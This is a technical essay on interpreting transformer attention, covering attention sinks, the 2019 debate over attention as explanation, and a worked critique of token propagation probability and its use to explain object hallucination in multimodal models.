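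The translation paper recommends leaving sink tokens out of any analysis based on attention. This works for finding which content word has the highest score, but rescaling the remaining scores to add up to 1 would hide how much the sink reduces the head's output. If a head gives 0.95 to the sink, 0.04 to "cat" and 0.01 to "the", "cat" would seem to receive 80% of the attention after rescaling, although the head adds almost nothing to the position.

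### Do sinks have a purpose?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention step averages content across positions, and after many layers the positions could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves them mostly unchanged. They derive an upper limit on how strongly a token at position *i* can affect the final vector at position *j*. To calculate it, they multiply the scores along each path from *i* to *j* through the layers, then add up the products. Weight that goes to a sink therefore lowers the limit for the other tokens. The derivation treats the scores as fixed, however, so it leaves out influence that passes through softmax, as when deleting "the" raised the score of "cat".

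They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. This fits the theory, but removing that token can also damage a model. In a smaller model that they trained with the token always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the spreading in Gemma could come from running it in conditions that were absent from its training.

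The training experiments avoid this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. The models trained at 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained at longer lengths had many more. The theory predicts this, since longer texts have more tokens to mix. The models' losses were similar.

It is less clear whether sinks increase with model size. Using a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found a sink in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This means that at least 63% of all attention in the largest model goes to the first token. But Gu and colleagues compared five model families at their lower threshold and found that sinks increased with size only in Pythia.

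Other results suggest that a model can do without sinks if it has another way to reduce a head's output. The gated and sigmoid models are one example. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sinks can be suppressed without making a language model worse, though it gives sinks a different role, biasing some heads towards nearby tokens. In masked diffusion language models, which revise a whole text over several steps, sinks move from step to step, and masking the main ones does little harm, according to earlier work cited in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The simplest reading is that heads need a way to switch off and that softmax models use a token for this. One benefit of switching off may be that it limits how much tokens mix.

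### What the rest of the layer can undo

Even a large vector from attention may have little effect when added to the residual stream, because layer normalization rescales the sum, so the effect depends on what the stream already holds. Suppose attention adds (0, 1) to a position that holds (1, 1). With rescaling to length 1, the position's vector changes from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.45, 0.89). If the position holds (1000, 1) instead, the second number changes only from 0.001 to 0.002.

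Vectors like the second one do occur. Sun and colleagues tracked massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of a few tokens' vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 produces them, they persist through the middle of the model, and the feed-forward block of layer 31 removes them by adding values of similar size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those entries. After normalization, such a token's vector is nearly the same whatever the text, which helps explain why its key can score highly against so many different queries.

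These extreme values affect only a handful of tokens, so they aren't evidence that feed-forward blocks usually overwhelm attention. But they show that a later block can remove something almost completely without changing the earlier layers' attention scores. If attention adds (0, 2) to an ordinary position and the next feed-forward block adds (0, −2), that layer's attention scores are the same as if the content had stayed.

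### Different scores with the same output

A head can sometimes produce the same output with different attention scores. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3. Scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the highest score in the first set and the lowest in the second.

This is the simplest case of the non-uniqueness that Brunner and colleagues proved. If value vectors have *d* entries, keeping the output fixed imposes *d* equations on the *n* scores, one score per token, and making the scores add up to 1 imposes one more. When *n* is at least *d* + 2, the scores can change in at least one direction without breaking these equations. Softmax scores are always above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. Qiu and colleagues' models have heads whose value vectors have 128 entries, so the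 result applies from 130 tokens on, which is a short prompt today.

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention scores that cannot affect the output. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this makes a difference only for long enough sequences, and that it removes weight that cancels completely but does not account for value vectors that are merely short.

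Attention logits aren't unique either, since different logits can give identical attention scores. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias term many models add to their keys changes every logit for a given query by the same amount, which softmax cancels.

The proof applies only to one head at one position, and it treats the scores as free to take any value, whereas a real head must compute them from a query and the existing keys. A query with 128 entries gives the head only 128 numbers to adjust, however long the prompt is, so most of the alternative patterns could not come from any query. The scores the model computed are still the ones it used, but the proof shows that we can't infer from the output that attention must have gone to a particular token.

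### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, before most of this work on transformers, three papers argued about whether attention scores explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a running state as it goes.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention scores explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different scores should lead to a different prediction. On tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions, the scores generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of the model fixed and often found very different scores for the same input that left the prediction almost unchanged.

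Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention scores to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest score usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the decision. When they removed scores one after another until the decision changed, following the attention ranking often took more removals than following a ranking based on gradients. They concluded that attention is too noisy a guide to importance for researchers to depend on.

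Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked new scores separately for each input, without requiring that a trained model could produce them. They instead trained complete models to match the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original. This was harder, and their success varied between datasets. They also tested the scores in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original scores helped this network more than scores from the models trained to differ, so the original scores had captured something about which words matter for the task. On some datasets, equal attention to every word worked about as well as learned attention, so those datasets are poor tests of either side's claim.

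Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted something close to *the* explanation, an account that is faithful to the model and that no very different account could replace. Serrano and Smith had a narrower standard, that attention should rank the inputs by their effect on the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can offer *an* explanation even if others exist, and that a plausible account may be enough for some purposes. The findings are mostly compatible, because a set of scores can contain real information about a task and still be a poor ranking of what changed a particular answer.

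Serrano and Smith's standard is the closest to the one researchers generally apply to information flow. Whether removing a highly scored token has the predicted effect therefore matters more here than whether an alternative explanation exists.

### What carries over to current models

Researchers still cite the dispute, often in shortened form. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that attention is not a faithful explanation because different attention maps can lead to the same prediction. They study reasoning models using attention scores multiplied by gradients. Their argument is a fair reason for caution, but it leaves out Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. The 2019 experiments also can't settle whether attention is a faithful explanation in a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text.

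The models of 2019 had one or two attention layers, and their predictions followed almost directly from those layers, whereas Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads in 126 layers. In a model that large, neither an alternative pattern nor a high score in one head is much evidence about the whole model. Replacing all attention with equal weights was harmless in some of the older models, but it would not be in a decoder, where attention is the only route between positions. Attention as a whole is clearly necessary, but it is still unclear what individual scores show.

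The weak correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects seems to carry over from recurrent models to transformers. Abnar and Zuidema found it in the deeper layers of a transformer, although their model was small and had no causal mask. Short value vectors are a bigger problem in decoders than in recurrent models, because so much attention goes to sinks, which tend to have short value vectors. Different attention weights can also produce the same output in more cases now that prompts are longer.

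Serrano and Smith's removal test can mislead in a decoder, where the first token often has the highest score. Their test removes the highest-scoring token and rescales the rest, which shifts its weight onto the other tokens, just as masking a sink does in a knockout study. A large change in the output would therefore not show that the first token had supplied any content.

Attention maps are easier to read in models without sinks, but the scores still don't show how much of a head's output is passed on. In Qiu and colleagues' design, the gate scales that output after the scores have been used to compute it. A head can give "cat" a score of 0.67 and then have its output multiplied by 0.01, and the attention map would look the same if the gate were fully open.

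## What is token propagation probability and how is it computed?

Token propagation probability is the chance, over many random inputs, that a small change in a token's attention logit would change its attention score if softmax were replaced by a piecewise linear function. It is computed from the same logits as the attention score. Bao and colleagues called it signal propagation probability, and Tang and colleagues gave it its current name.

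### Replacing softmax with a straight line

Bao and colleagues wanted to calculate how a score behaves on random inputs, but softmax's exponentials make that hard. They therefore used a simpler function, which they say keeps the structure of attention as close to softmax as possible.

Start with *T* tokens whose logits are all zero, so that each has a score of 1/*T*. If one logit rises by a small amount δ, that token's score rises by about δ/*T* − δ/*T*², and every other score falls by about δ/*T*². Adding up the effects of all the logits gives the first-order expansion of softmax at zero. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for the logit of token *i* and *z̄* for the mean logit, it is

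$$s_i\approx\frac1T+\frac{z_i}{T}-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{j=1}^{T}z_j=\frac{1+z_i-\bar z}{T}$$

In "the cat slept", the logits are 0, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1. The formula gives scores of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, while softmax gives 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The match improves as the logits get closer together. For logits of 0.2, 0 and −0.2, every score is within 0.005 of the softmax value.

When the logits are further apart, the formula can give values below 0 or above 1. Bao and colleagues clip these to 0 and 1:

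$$\tilde s_i=\min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1+z_i-\bar z}{T}\right\}\right\}$$

A token is active if its value before clipping already lies between 0 and 1, which is the same as

$$-1\le z_i-\bar z\le T-1$$

"The" has a logit exactly 1 below the mean, so it sits on the lower limit and just counts as active.

### One draw with five tokens

Take five tokens with logits 7, 1, 1, 1 and −5. Their mean is 1.

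| Token | Logit | Logit minus mean | Softmax score | Value before clipping | Value after clipping | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6 | 99.3% | 1.4 | 1 | No |
| Second, third and fourth (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Fifth | −5 | −6 | 0.0006% | −1 | 0 | No |

The first token gets nearly all the attention and the fifth gets almost none, but both count as inactive. The three tokens that together get less than 1% of the attention count as active.

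This happens because the clipped function is flat above its upper limit and below its lower one. Raising the first token's logit from 7 to 7.1 moves its value before clipping from 1.4 to 1.416, but clipping keeps its score at 1. Raising the second token's logit from 1 to 1.1 moves its score from 0.2 to 0.216. The definition depends only on whether a small change in a token's logit changes its score, not on how large the score is.

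Softmax has no flat parts, so the same two changes would raise the first token's softmax score from 99.26% to 99.33% and the second token's from 0.246% to 0.272%. The first token's score would rise by more percentage points than the second's, although the clipped function's output doesn't change. In this draw, then, the test doesn't rank the tokens by how sensitive their softmax scores are.

A token can also pass on its content when its score is flat. The first token's value vector gets a weight of 1, so all of it, including any change to it, enters the head's output. Bao and colleagues write that clipping hinders a token from contributing to the attention layer. This is true of the fifth token, whose value vector gets a weight of 0, but not of the first.

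An inactive token can also affect the others through the mean. Raising the first logit by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.02 and lowers each middle token's clipped score by 0.004. The clipped scores in this draw add up to 1.6, so unlike attention scores, they aren't shares of a total.

### Longer inputs

The upper limit rises as the input gets longer. With 1,000 tokens, it is 999 above the mean logit. For logits of ordinary size, only the lower limit matters, so a token is active whenever its logit is no more than 1 below the mean.

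If one of 1,000 tokens has a logit of 10 and the rest have logits of 0, softmax gives that token about 96% of the attention. The mean logit is only 0.01, so all 1,000 tokens lie within the limits and are active. A token that dominates attention can therefore count as inactive in a short input and active in a long one. The straight-line formula gives the dominant token a score of only about 1.1% because it has no exponential to magnify the difference between logits.

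The same calculation applies to an attention sink in a long prompt. A single token with a high logit hardly changes the mean, so whether the other tokens are active depends mostly on how far apart their logits are. The sink can receive most of the attention weight without making any of them inactive.

### The link with training

The test makes more sense as part of a theory of training. Training adjusts a model's matrices in small steps, and the gradient of the prediction error gives the direction of each step. Bao and colleagues combine a head's query and key matrices into one matrix, *W<sub>QK</sub>*. With *x<sub>i</sub>* for the vector of token *i* and *x<sub>T</sub>* for the vector of the last token, which supplies the query, the logits are

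$$z_i=\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_T}{\lambda}$$

where λ is usually the square root of the vector's dimension. They then study a transformer with one layer and one head, without layer normalization and without the non-linear function in the feed-forward block. It predicts the vector of the next token, and its loss is half the squared distance from the right one.

*W<sub>QK</sub>* can affect this model's output only through the attention scores. Write *e* for the error in the output, *u<sub>i</sub>* for what token *i* would add to the output at a score of 1, and *x̄* for the average of all the token vectors. With clipped scores in place of softmax, the gradient is

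$$\nabla_{W_{QK}}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\left(e^{\top}u_i\right)\frac{(x_i-\bar x)\,x_T^{\top}}{\lambda T}\right]$$

The sum covers only active tokens. An inactive token's score does not change when *W<sub>QK</sub>* changes slightly, so training cannot use that score to adjust *W<sub>QK</sub>*. The "signal" in "signal propagation probability" is this response of a token's score to small changes in *W<sub>QK</sub>*. It concerns how the model learns where to attend, and a token can contribute a great deal to the output without producing it.

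An active token adds almost nothing to the gradient if its value vector is close to zero, because the factor *e*<sup>⊤</sup>*u<sub>i</sub>* depends on that vector. The activity test uses only logits, so it omits this factor.

Inactive tokens still enter the gradient through *x̄*. Bao and colleagues treat such cross-effects as negligible in long inputs because each is about *T* times smaller than a token's effect on its own score. But there are also about *T* times as many cross-effects, so together they can be as large as the effects the analysis keeps.

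### From one draw to a probability

One input gives a yes or a no for each position. Token propagation probability is how often the answer is yes over random inputs, with the model's matrices held fixed:

$$\rho_i=\mathbb{P}\left(0\le\frac{1+z_i-\bar z}{T}\le1\right)$$

Tang and colleagues use the same definition, with λ set to the square root of the dimension. Like Bao and colleagues, they assume that *W<sub>QK</sub>* is independent of the input and that all the randomness comes from the tokens. But they interpret the quantity as the probability that a token passes its information on to other tokens, whereas Bao and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a signal reaches the training gradient.

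The formula always uses the last token's query, so it covers only one receiving position. As a model generates text, each new token becomes the last one, and *T* grows by one. Using an earlier token's query requires leaving out the later positions, because their masked logits are minus infinity, which would make the mean minus infinity too.

For a trained model, Bao and colleagues estimate each position's probability as the share of inputs in a batch for which that position is active. If position 10 were active in 48 of 64 inputs, its probability would be 0.75. In their experiments, they run the models with ordinary softmax and use the clipped function only for the test.

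The word at position 10 differs between inputs, so 0.75 describes a position in one head over a collection of texts, not a particular word in a particular prompt. For a single prompt, the test gives only "active" or "inactive". Getting a number between 0 and 1 for that prompt requires averaging over something else, such as heads, layers or successive queries, which produces a different quantity from the one defined.

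### A mix-up with sparsemax

Tang and colleagues write that they use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax that Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. The formulas that follow come from Bao and colleagues' clipped expansion. Bao and colleagues also mention sparsemax, but note that its form differs slightly from their function.

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every logit and sets negative results to zero. The threshold is the value that makes the resulting scores add up to 1. For the five-token draw, the threshold is 6 and the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, whereas the clipped expansion gives 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

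Sparsemax and the clipped expansion differ substantially on long inputs. As long as every token has a positive score, sparsemax gives token *i* a score of 1/*T* + *z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*, which reaches zero when the logit is 1/*T* below the mean. With 1,000 tokens, that is 0.001 below the mean, whereas the clipped expansion reaches zero at 1 below the mean. Someone who took the name literally and computed the measure with sparsemax would therefore find a different set of active tokens.

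### The random-walk model

Counting shows which positions are active in one model. To find out how this depends on *W<sub>QK</sub>*, Bao and colleagues modeled text as a random walk. The first token's vector comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and each later vector is the previous one plus a new random step from the same distribution. They give a token's position as a fraction of the input, θ = *i*/*T*, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

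The typical length of the vectors in a random walk grows with the square root of their position, so those at position 1,000 are about 32 times as long as those at position 1. The logits therefore grow with the length of the input, and the simplification for logits of ordinary size no longer holds. The upper limit matters again, while the 1 in the numerator becomes negligible. A token is then active if its logit lies between the mean and about *T* above it.

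The expected logit follows from the way the walk is built. The last vector is *x<sub>i</sub>* plus all the later steps, and those steps are independent of *x<sub>i</sub>* and have mean zero. Only the product of *x<sub>i</sub>* with itself remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_i]}{\lambda}=i\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W)}{\lambda}\qquad\text{with}\qquad W=W_{QK}\Sigma$$

Here tr(*W*) is the trace of *W*, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The expected logit rises in equal steps along the input if the trace is positive and falls if it is negative. Its average over all positions is about half its value at the end. Subtracting this average and dividing by *T* gives the expected value before clipping:

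$$\mu(\theta)=\left(\theta-\tfrac12\right)\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W)}{\lambda}$$

The variance takes one more step. In a long input, *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄* has covariance *T*(θ² − θ + 1/3)Σ, the last vector has covariance *T*Σ, and the covariance between the two is *T*(θ − 1/2)Σ. If *W<sub>QK</sub>* is symmetric, the standard result for a product of two normal vectors gives

$$v(\theta)=\left[\left(\theta^2-\theta+\tfrac13\right)+\left(\theta-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W^2)}{\lambda^2}=\left(2\theta^2-2\theta+\tfrac{7}{12}\right)\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W^2)}{\lambda^2}$$

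Bao and colleagues have 2θ² + 7/12 in the last bracket, without the −2θ. Their proof splits the variance into several sums, one of which starts with *T*²*i* instead of 3*T*²*i*. Correcting that term restores the −2θ. The corrected variance is smallest in the middle of the input, where a token's vector tends to be closest to the average, while the published variance keeps growing towards the end. Tang and colleagues repeat the published version.

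### The closed formula

Bao and colleagues then treat the value before clipping as normally distributed. This is reasonable when many eigenvalues contribute, because the value is then a sum of many small terms. They summarize the matrix in two numbers:

$$\xi=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(W)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W^2)}}\qquad\qquad\eta=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W^2)}}{\lambda}$$

The trace of *W*² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so η measures how large the eigenvalues are. The size of ξ shows how far they agree in sign and size. It is largest, at √*d* for vectors with *d* entries, when all the eigenvalues are equal, and it is zero when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. The probability that the value lies between 0 and 1 is

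$$\rho(\theta)=\Phi\left(\frac{(\theta-\frac12)\,\xi}{\sigma(\theta)}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{(\theta-\frac12)\,\xi-\frac1\eta}{\sigma(\theta)}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The published σ(θ) is √(2θ² + 7/12), and the corrected one is √(2θ² − 2θ + 7/12).

If ξ = 5 and η = 0.5, then 1/η = 2. At the end of the input, (θ − 1/2)ξ is 2.5 and the published σ is 1.61. The two fractions are 2.5/1.61 ≈ 1.56 and 0.5/1.61 ≈ 0.31. Their values under Φ are 0.94 and 0.62, and the probability is their difference, 0.32.

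| Relative position θ | Published variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The correction changes little at the start and in the middle, but it turns a low hump into a sharp peak. Three quarters of the way through, a token is active in 95% of inputs instead of 55%.

The probabilities are low at the two ends for opposite reasons. Tokens at the start usually have logits far below the mean, so their clipped scores are 0. At the end, the logit is often so high that the clipped score is 1. This happens in 62% of inputs with the published variance and 74% with the corrected one. As in the five-token draw, a low probability can mean either very weak or very strong attention.

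The formula also requires *W<sub>QK</sub>* to be symmetric. Trained models learn their query and key matrices separately, so the product generally isn't symmetric. Both papers suggest replacing *W<sub>QK</sub>* with the average of itself and its transpose. This doesn't change a vector's logit with itself, but it changes the logit between two different tokens. In the extreme case, the transpose is the negative of the matrix and the average is zero, so every logit would be zero and every token would be active regardless of what the original head did.

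### Localized, uniform and vanishing

Bao and colleagues distinguish three regimes based on the eigenspectrum of *W*. An example with a single head and vectors of 4,096 entries illustrates all three. With λ = √4096 = 64, η is the root mean square of the eigenvalues, and ξη is 64 times their mean.

| Eigenvalues of *W* | ξ | η | Regime | Probability of being active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.0625 | 64 | 0.0625 | Localized | Near 1 from θ = 0.5 to 0.75, near 0 elsewhere |
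| Half 0.0625, half −0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | Uniform | About 0.5 everywhere |
| Half 100, half −100 | 0 | 100 | Vanishing | Below 0.02 everywhere |

In the **localized** case, the eigenvalues are small and lie close together around a nonzero mean. In the limit, η goes to zero while the product ξη approaches a fixed number *r*. The randomness disappears, and the value before clipping is *r*(θ − 1/2). If *r* is between 0 and 2, this value lies between 0 and 1 throughout the second half of the input. If *r* is above 2, the value passes 1 before the end, and the active tokens lie between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/*r*. In the example, *r* is 4, so the active tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.75. A negative *r* gives the mirror image in the first half. The error in the variance doesn't affect these limits, since the variance goes to zero either way.

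The active tokens in this regime differ from those with the highest attention scores. With *r* = 4, the expected logit rises by 4 with each token. In a walk of 1,000 tokens, softmax therefore gives nearly all its weight to the last few tokens, well outside the window. As *r* grows, the window narrows towards the middle of the input, while the highest logits stay at the end.

Real heads can only partly approach the limit. Bao and colleagues plot a case with ξ = 512 and η = 0.01, where the window runs from 0.5 to about 0.7. Since ξ cannot exceed √*d*, this case would require vectors with at least 262,144 entries. The bound is tighter in a model with several heads. If queries and keys have 128 entries, *W<sub>QK</sub>* has at most 128 non-zero eigenvalues, so a symmetric *W<sub>QK</sub>* cannot have ξ above about 11.3, and the edges of the window become gradual.

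In the **uniform** case, positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, but their squares have a finite sum. The expected logit is then the same at every position. If η is also small, the value before clipping is above or below zero about equally often and rarely reaches 1, so each token is active about half the time.

As ξ goes to zero with η fixed, the probability can still vary with position because the variance depends on position. Bao and colleagues state that the probability becomes flat for any fixed η, but their proof factors ξ out of a term that doesn't contain it, which makes that term seem to vanish. At ξ = 0 and η = 1, their formula gives 0.40 at the start of the input and 0.23 at the end. With the corrected variance, it gives 0.40 at both ends and 0.50 in the middle.

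In the vanishing case, the eigenvalues are so large that the logits lie very far apart. Nearly every token falls below the lower limit or above the upper one, so the token propagation probability goes to zero at every position.

The probability can be close to zero for every token even when attention is at its most concentrated. When logits lie very far apart, softmax gives almost all its weight to one token. Bao and colleagues simulated random walks of 40 tokens and measured the entropy of the attention scores, which is zero when a single token receives all the attention. With the largest eigenvalues they tried, the entropy was below 0.1.

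### What independent tokens would give

Tang and colleagues replace the random walk with the assumption that the token vectors are independent draws from a single normal distribution with mean *m* and covariance Σ. They then give the same mean, variance and closed formula as Bao and colleagues, all of which depend on position.

The position-dependent mean doesn't follow from independent tokens. For any token before the last, *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>T</sub>* are independent, so the expected logit is

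$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]=\frac{m^{\top}W_{QK}\,m}{\sqrt d}\qquad\text{for } i<T$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *i*, so independent tokens have the same expected logit at every position except the last. The last token's vector also supplies the query, which adds tr(*W*)/√*d* to its expected logit. In the random walk, the expected logit rises with *i* because *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>T</sub>* share their first *i* steps.

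The variance cannot depend on position either. When the tokens are independent and identically distributed, swapping two of the earlier tokens does not change the probability of any input, so all positions before the last must have the same token propagation probability.

That common value is easy to estimate when *m* is zero and the input is long. Independent vectors don't get longer with position, so the logits stay moderate in size and the upper limit can be ignored. The difference between a token's logit and the mean has a standard deviation of about η, and the token is active unless its logit is more than 1 below the mean. The probability is therefore about Φ(1/η). For η = 0.5 this is 0.98 at every position before the last, compared with values from 0.0005 to 0.95 for the random walk.

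If the logits stay small compared with *T*, Φ(1/η) falls towards 0.5 as η grows, but never below it. Tang and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues for the localized and vanishing regimes, but under their own assumption neither regime occurs when the input is long.

Neither assumption describes real text well. The independence assumption fails because words in a sentence depend on one another. The random walk allows for dependence between neighbours, but its vectors grow along the input, while layer normalization in a real transformer keeps them at a standard size. Bao and colleagues defend the walk by comparing it with a 2016 model of word vectors by Arora and colleagues, in which a hidden topic vector changes slowly through a text and words that fit the topic better are more likely to appear. The comparison is loose because Arora's model moves only the topic vector, in tiny steps, while the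 walk moves the token vectors themselves by full steps.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real data doesn't fit their assumption perfectly, and the active positions in their trained models don't form the single block that the formula predicts. Counting active tokens on real inputs doesn't require either assumption, the normal approximation, or a symmetric *W<sub>QK</sub>*.

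## Does token propagation probability explain information flow better than attention scores do?

On the evidence so far, token propagation probability probably doesn't explain information flow better than attention scores do. A head's attention scores determine which tokens count as active in a given prompt, so token propagation probability adds no information about that head beyond the scores, though it might summarize them more usefully. Tang and colleagues argue for it using the practical problem of multimodal models that describe objects missing from the picture.

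### Anchor tokens

If a model mentions a car when captioning a photo of an empty street, the car is an object hallucination. Tang and colleagues attribute such errors to overreliance on anchor tokens. An anchor collects content from the tokens before it, and later tokens then get that content from the anchor instead of from the original tokens. According to *TokenPenalty* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the idea of anchor tokens comes from the 2023 paper *Label Words are Anchors*, which multiplied attention scores by gradients and called a token an anchor if high values gathered on it.

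In a caption, for example, a full stop might collect the content of the first sentence and some of the picture's content. If the model writes its next sentence mainly from that full stop, it depends on one vector instead of several hundred image tokens. Tang and colleagues argue that a few such anchors can't hold all the visual detail and that more is lost as the text grows. The model then relies on its biases, such as a tendency to mention cars when it describes streets.

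OPERA, a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea during text generation. It penalizes reliance on such tokens and can make the model regenerate a passage. Tang and colleagues object that decoding methods of this kind can double or triple inference time. Their alternative, TAME, changes the spread of the query-key eigenvalues during generation, and they report that it adds no inference time.

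The argument starts from attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which represents each image as 576 tokens. In the first layer, attention spreads fairly evenly. In the middle and last layers, it falls mostly on the system prompt, the instruction and the generated text, with the system prompt taking the largest share and very little reaching the image tokens. But the system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from holding any visual information. They therefore can't be anchors for the image, and look more like attention sinks.

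Tokens in the instruction and the caption come after the picture and could be anchors. On an attention map, a sink and an anchor both appear as a bright vertical line. Token propagation probability can't distinguish them either, because they differ in their value vectors and the measure uses only logits.

### Captions with and without hallucinations

Tang and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from captions by LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another multimodal model. Captions with hallucinated objects tended to have higher token propagation probabilities than captions without them. They conclude that hallucination is associated with tokens that propagate more.

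It is not obvious that a higher probability means more dependence on anchors. With 576 image tokens in the input, the upper limit of the activity test hardly ever matters, and a token is active unless its logit is more than 1 below the mean. If the logits follow a normal distribution, the share of active tokens depends only on how far apart they are:

| Standard deviation of the logits | Tokens that count as active | Attention on the top tenth of tokens |
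|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 22% |
| 1 | 84% | 39% |
| 2 | 69% | 76% |

Attention is flatter here when more tokens are active, which is the opposite of depending on a few anchors. Adding one strong anchor barely changes the number of active tokens, because a single high logit has little effect on the mean.

Real logits may not follow a normal distribution, and a skewed distribution could break this pattern. Still, if the comparison counted active tokens, its result is at least as consistent with flatter attention as with over-reliance on anchors. The result would then also conflict with Zhang and colleagues' claim that hallucination becomes more likely as attention becomes more concentrated (lower entropy).

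The comparison must have used more than the closed formula. Two captions from one model share the same query-key matrices, so the formula can give them different curves only if someone estimates a separate token covariance for each caption or group of captions.

Caption length is another possible explanation. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found at least one hallucinated object in 20.8% of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a limit of 64 tokens, and in 51.8% with a limit of 256. Longer captions have more chances to include a hallucinated object, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also rose, from 6.2% to 13.7%. A longer caption also changes the logits that the activity test averages. Ruling out length would require comparing captions of equal length, or comparing the moment before a hallucinated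 word with the moment before a correct word at a similar point in the text.

Even with length ruled out, an association with hallucination would not distinguish the measure from ordinary attention scores. *KVSmooth* (2026) links hallucination to attention sinks using the entropy of each row of attention scores, and uses that entropy to decide how strongly to smooth a token's keys and values.

### Localized probabilities and flatter attention

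Tang and colleagues write that when only a few tokens have a probability well above zero, a few anchors dominate attention. Bao and colleagues interpret their version of the probability similarly, but in their training experiment, the probabilities became more localized while attention became flatter.

They first ran a simulation with 300 random walks of 40 tokens, with 128 entries per token vector, and built query-key matrices with eigenvalues drawn from a normal distribution. For each choice of mean and spread, they drew ten matrices and averaged the results. The probabilities concentrated on fewer positions when the eigenvalues had a larger mean and a smaller spread, as the theory predicts. The result was similar whether or not the entries of the token vectors were correlated.

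The simulation is a reasonable check on the theory's approximations, since the formula assumes a normal distribution and a long input, while the simulation counts active tokens in short inputs. It does not test whether language resembles a random walk, because its tokens came from the same random walk that the theory assumes. The simulation also did not move content from one token to another, so it does not show whether active tokens influence an output.

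Next, Bao and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They added a penalty called LocAteR to the training loss *J*:

$$J+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(W_{QK}^{\top}W_{QK}\right)+\kappa_2\left(\mathrm{tr}(W_{QK})-1\right)^2$$

The first penalty term is the sum of the squared entries of the query-key matrix, so it keeps the eigenvalues small. The second pulls the sum of the eigenvalues towards 1, which keeps their mean away from zero. The experiments used a fixed κ<sub>1</sub> of 100 and values of κ<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 1, with 50,000 training steps on inputs of 64 tokens.

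With the full penalty, a plot of the probabilities over training had clear horizontal stripes, which means that certain positions were active much more often than others. Without the penalty, the probabilities were roughly uniform. A stronger penalty also gave higher attention entropy, so attention was spread more evenly in the runs where the probabilities were localized. The model also predicted text better with a stronger penalty.

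Attention maps from these runs would therefore look less localized. Tang and colleagues use "localized" both for the bright lines on LLaVA's attention maps and for a concentrated set of propagation probabilities. The training result suggests that these are different properties, and a theory about when the probabilities concentrate can't by itself explain the bright lines.

The stripes don't match the theory closely either. The penalty pushes the trace toward 1. If the token covariance is the identity matrix, a trace of 1 gives ξη = 1/√128 ≈ 0.09, far below 2, where the predicted window of active tokens starts to narrow. A larger token covariance could raise ξη to 2, but it wouldn't explain why the stripes are scattered.

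Stronger penalties also made the eigenvalues smaller, so the runs don't show how much of the improvement in predictions came from localized probabilities and how much from smaller query-key weights. Bao and colleagues say it remains unclear why localization goes with better performance. They found similar trends in deeper transformers, although their formal analysis mainly covers a single layer.

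### What could "polarized variance" mean?

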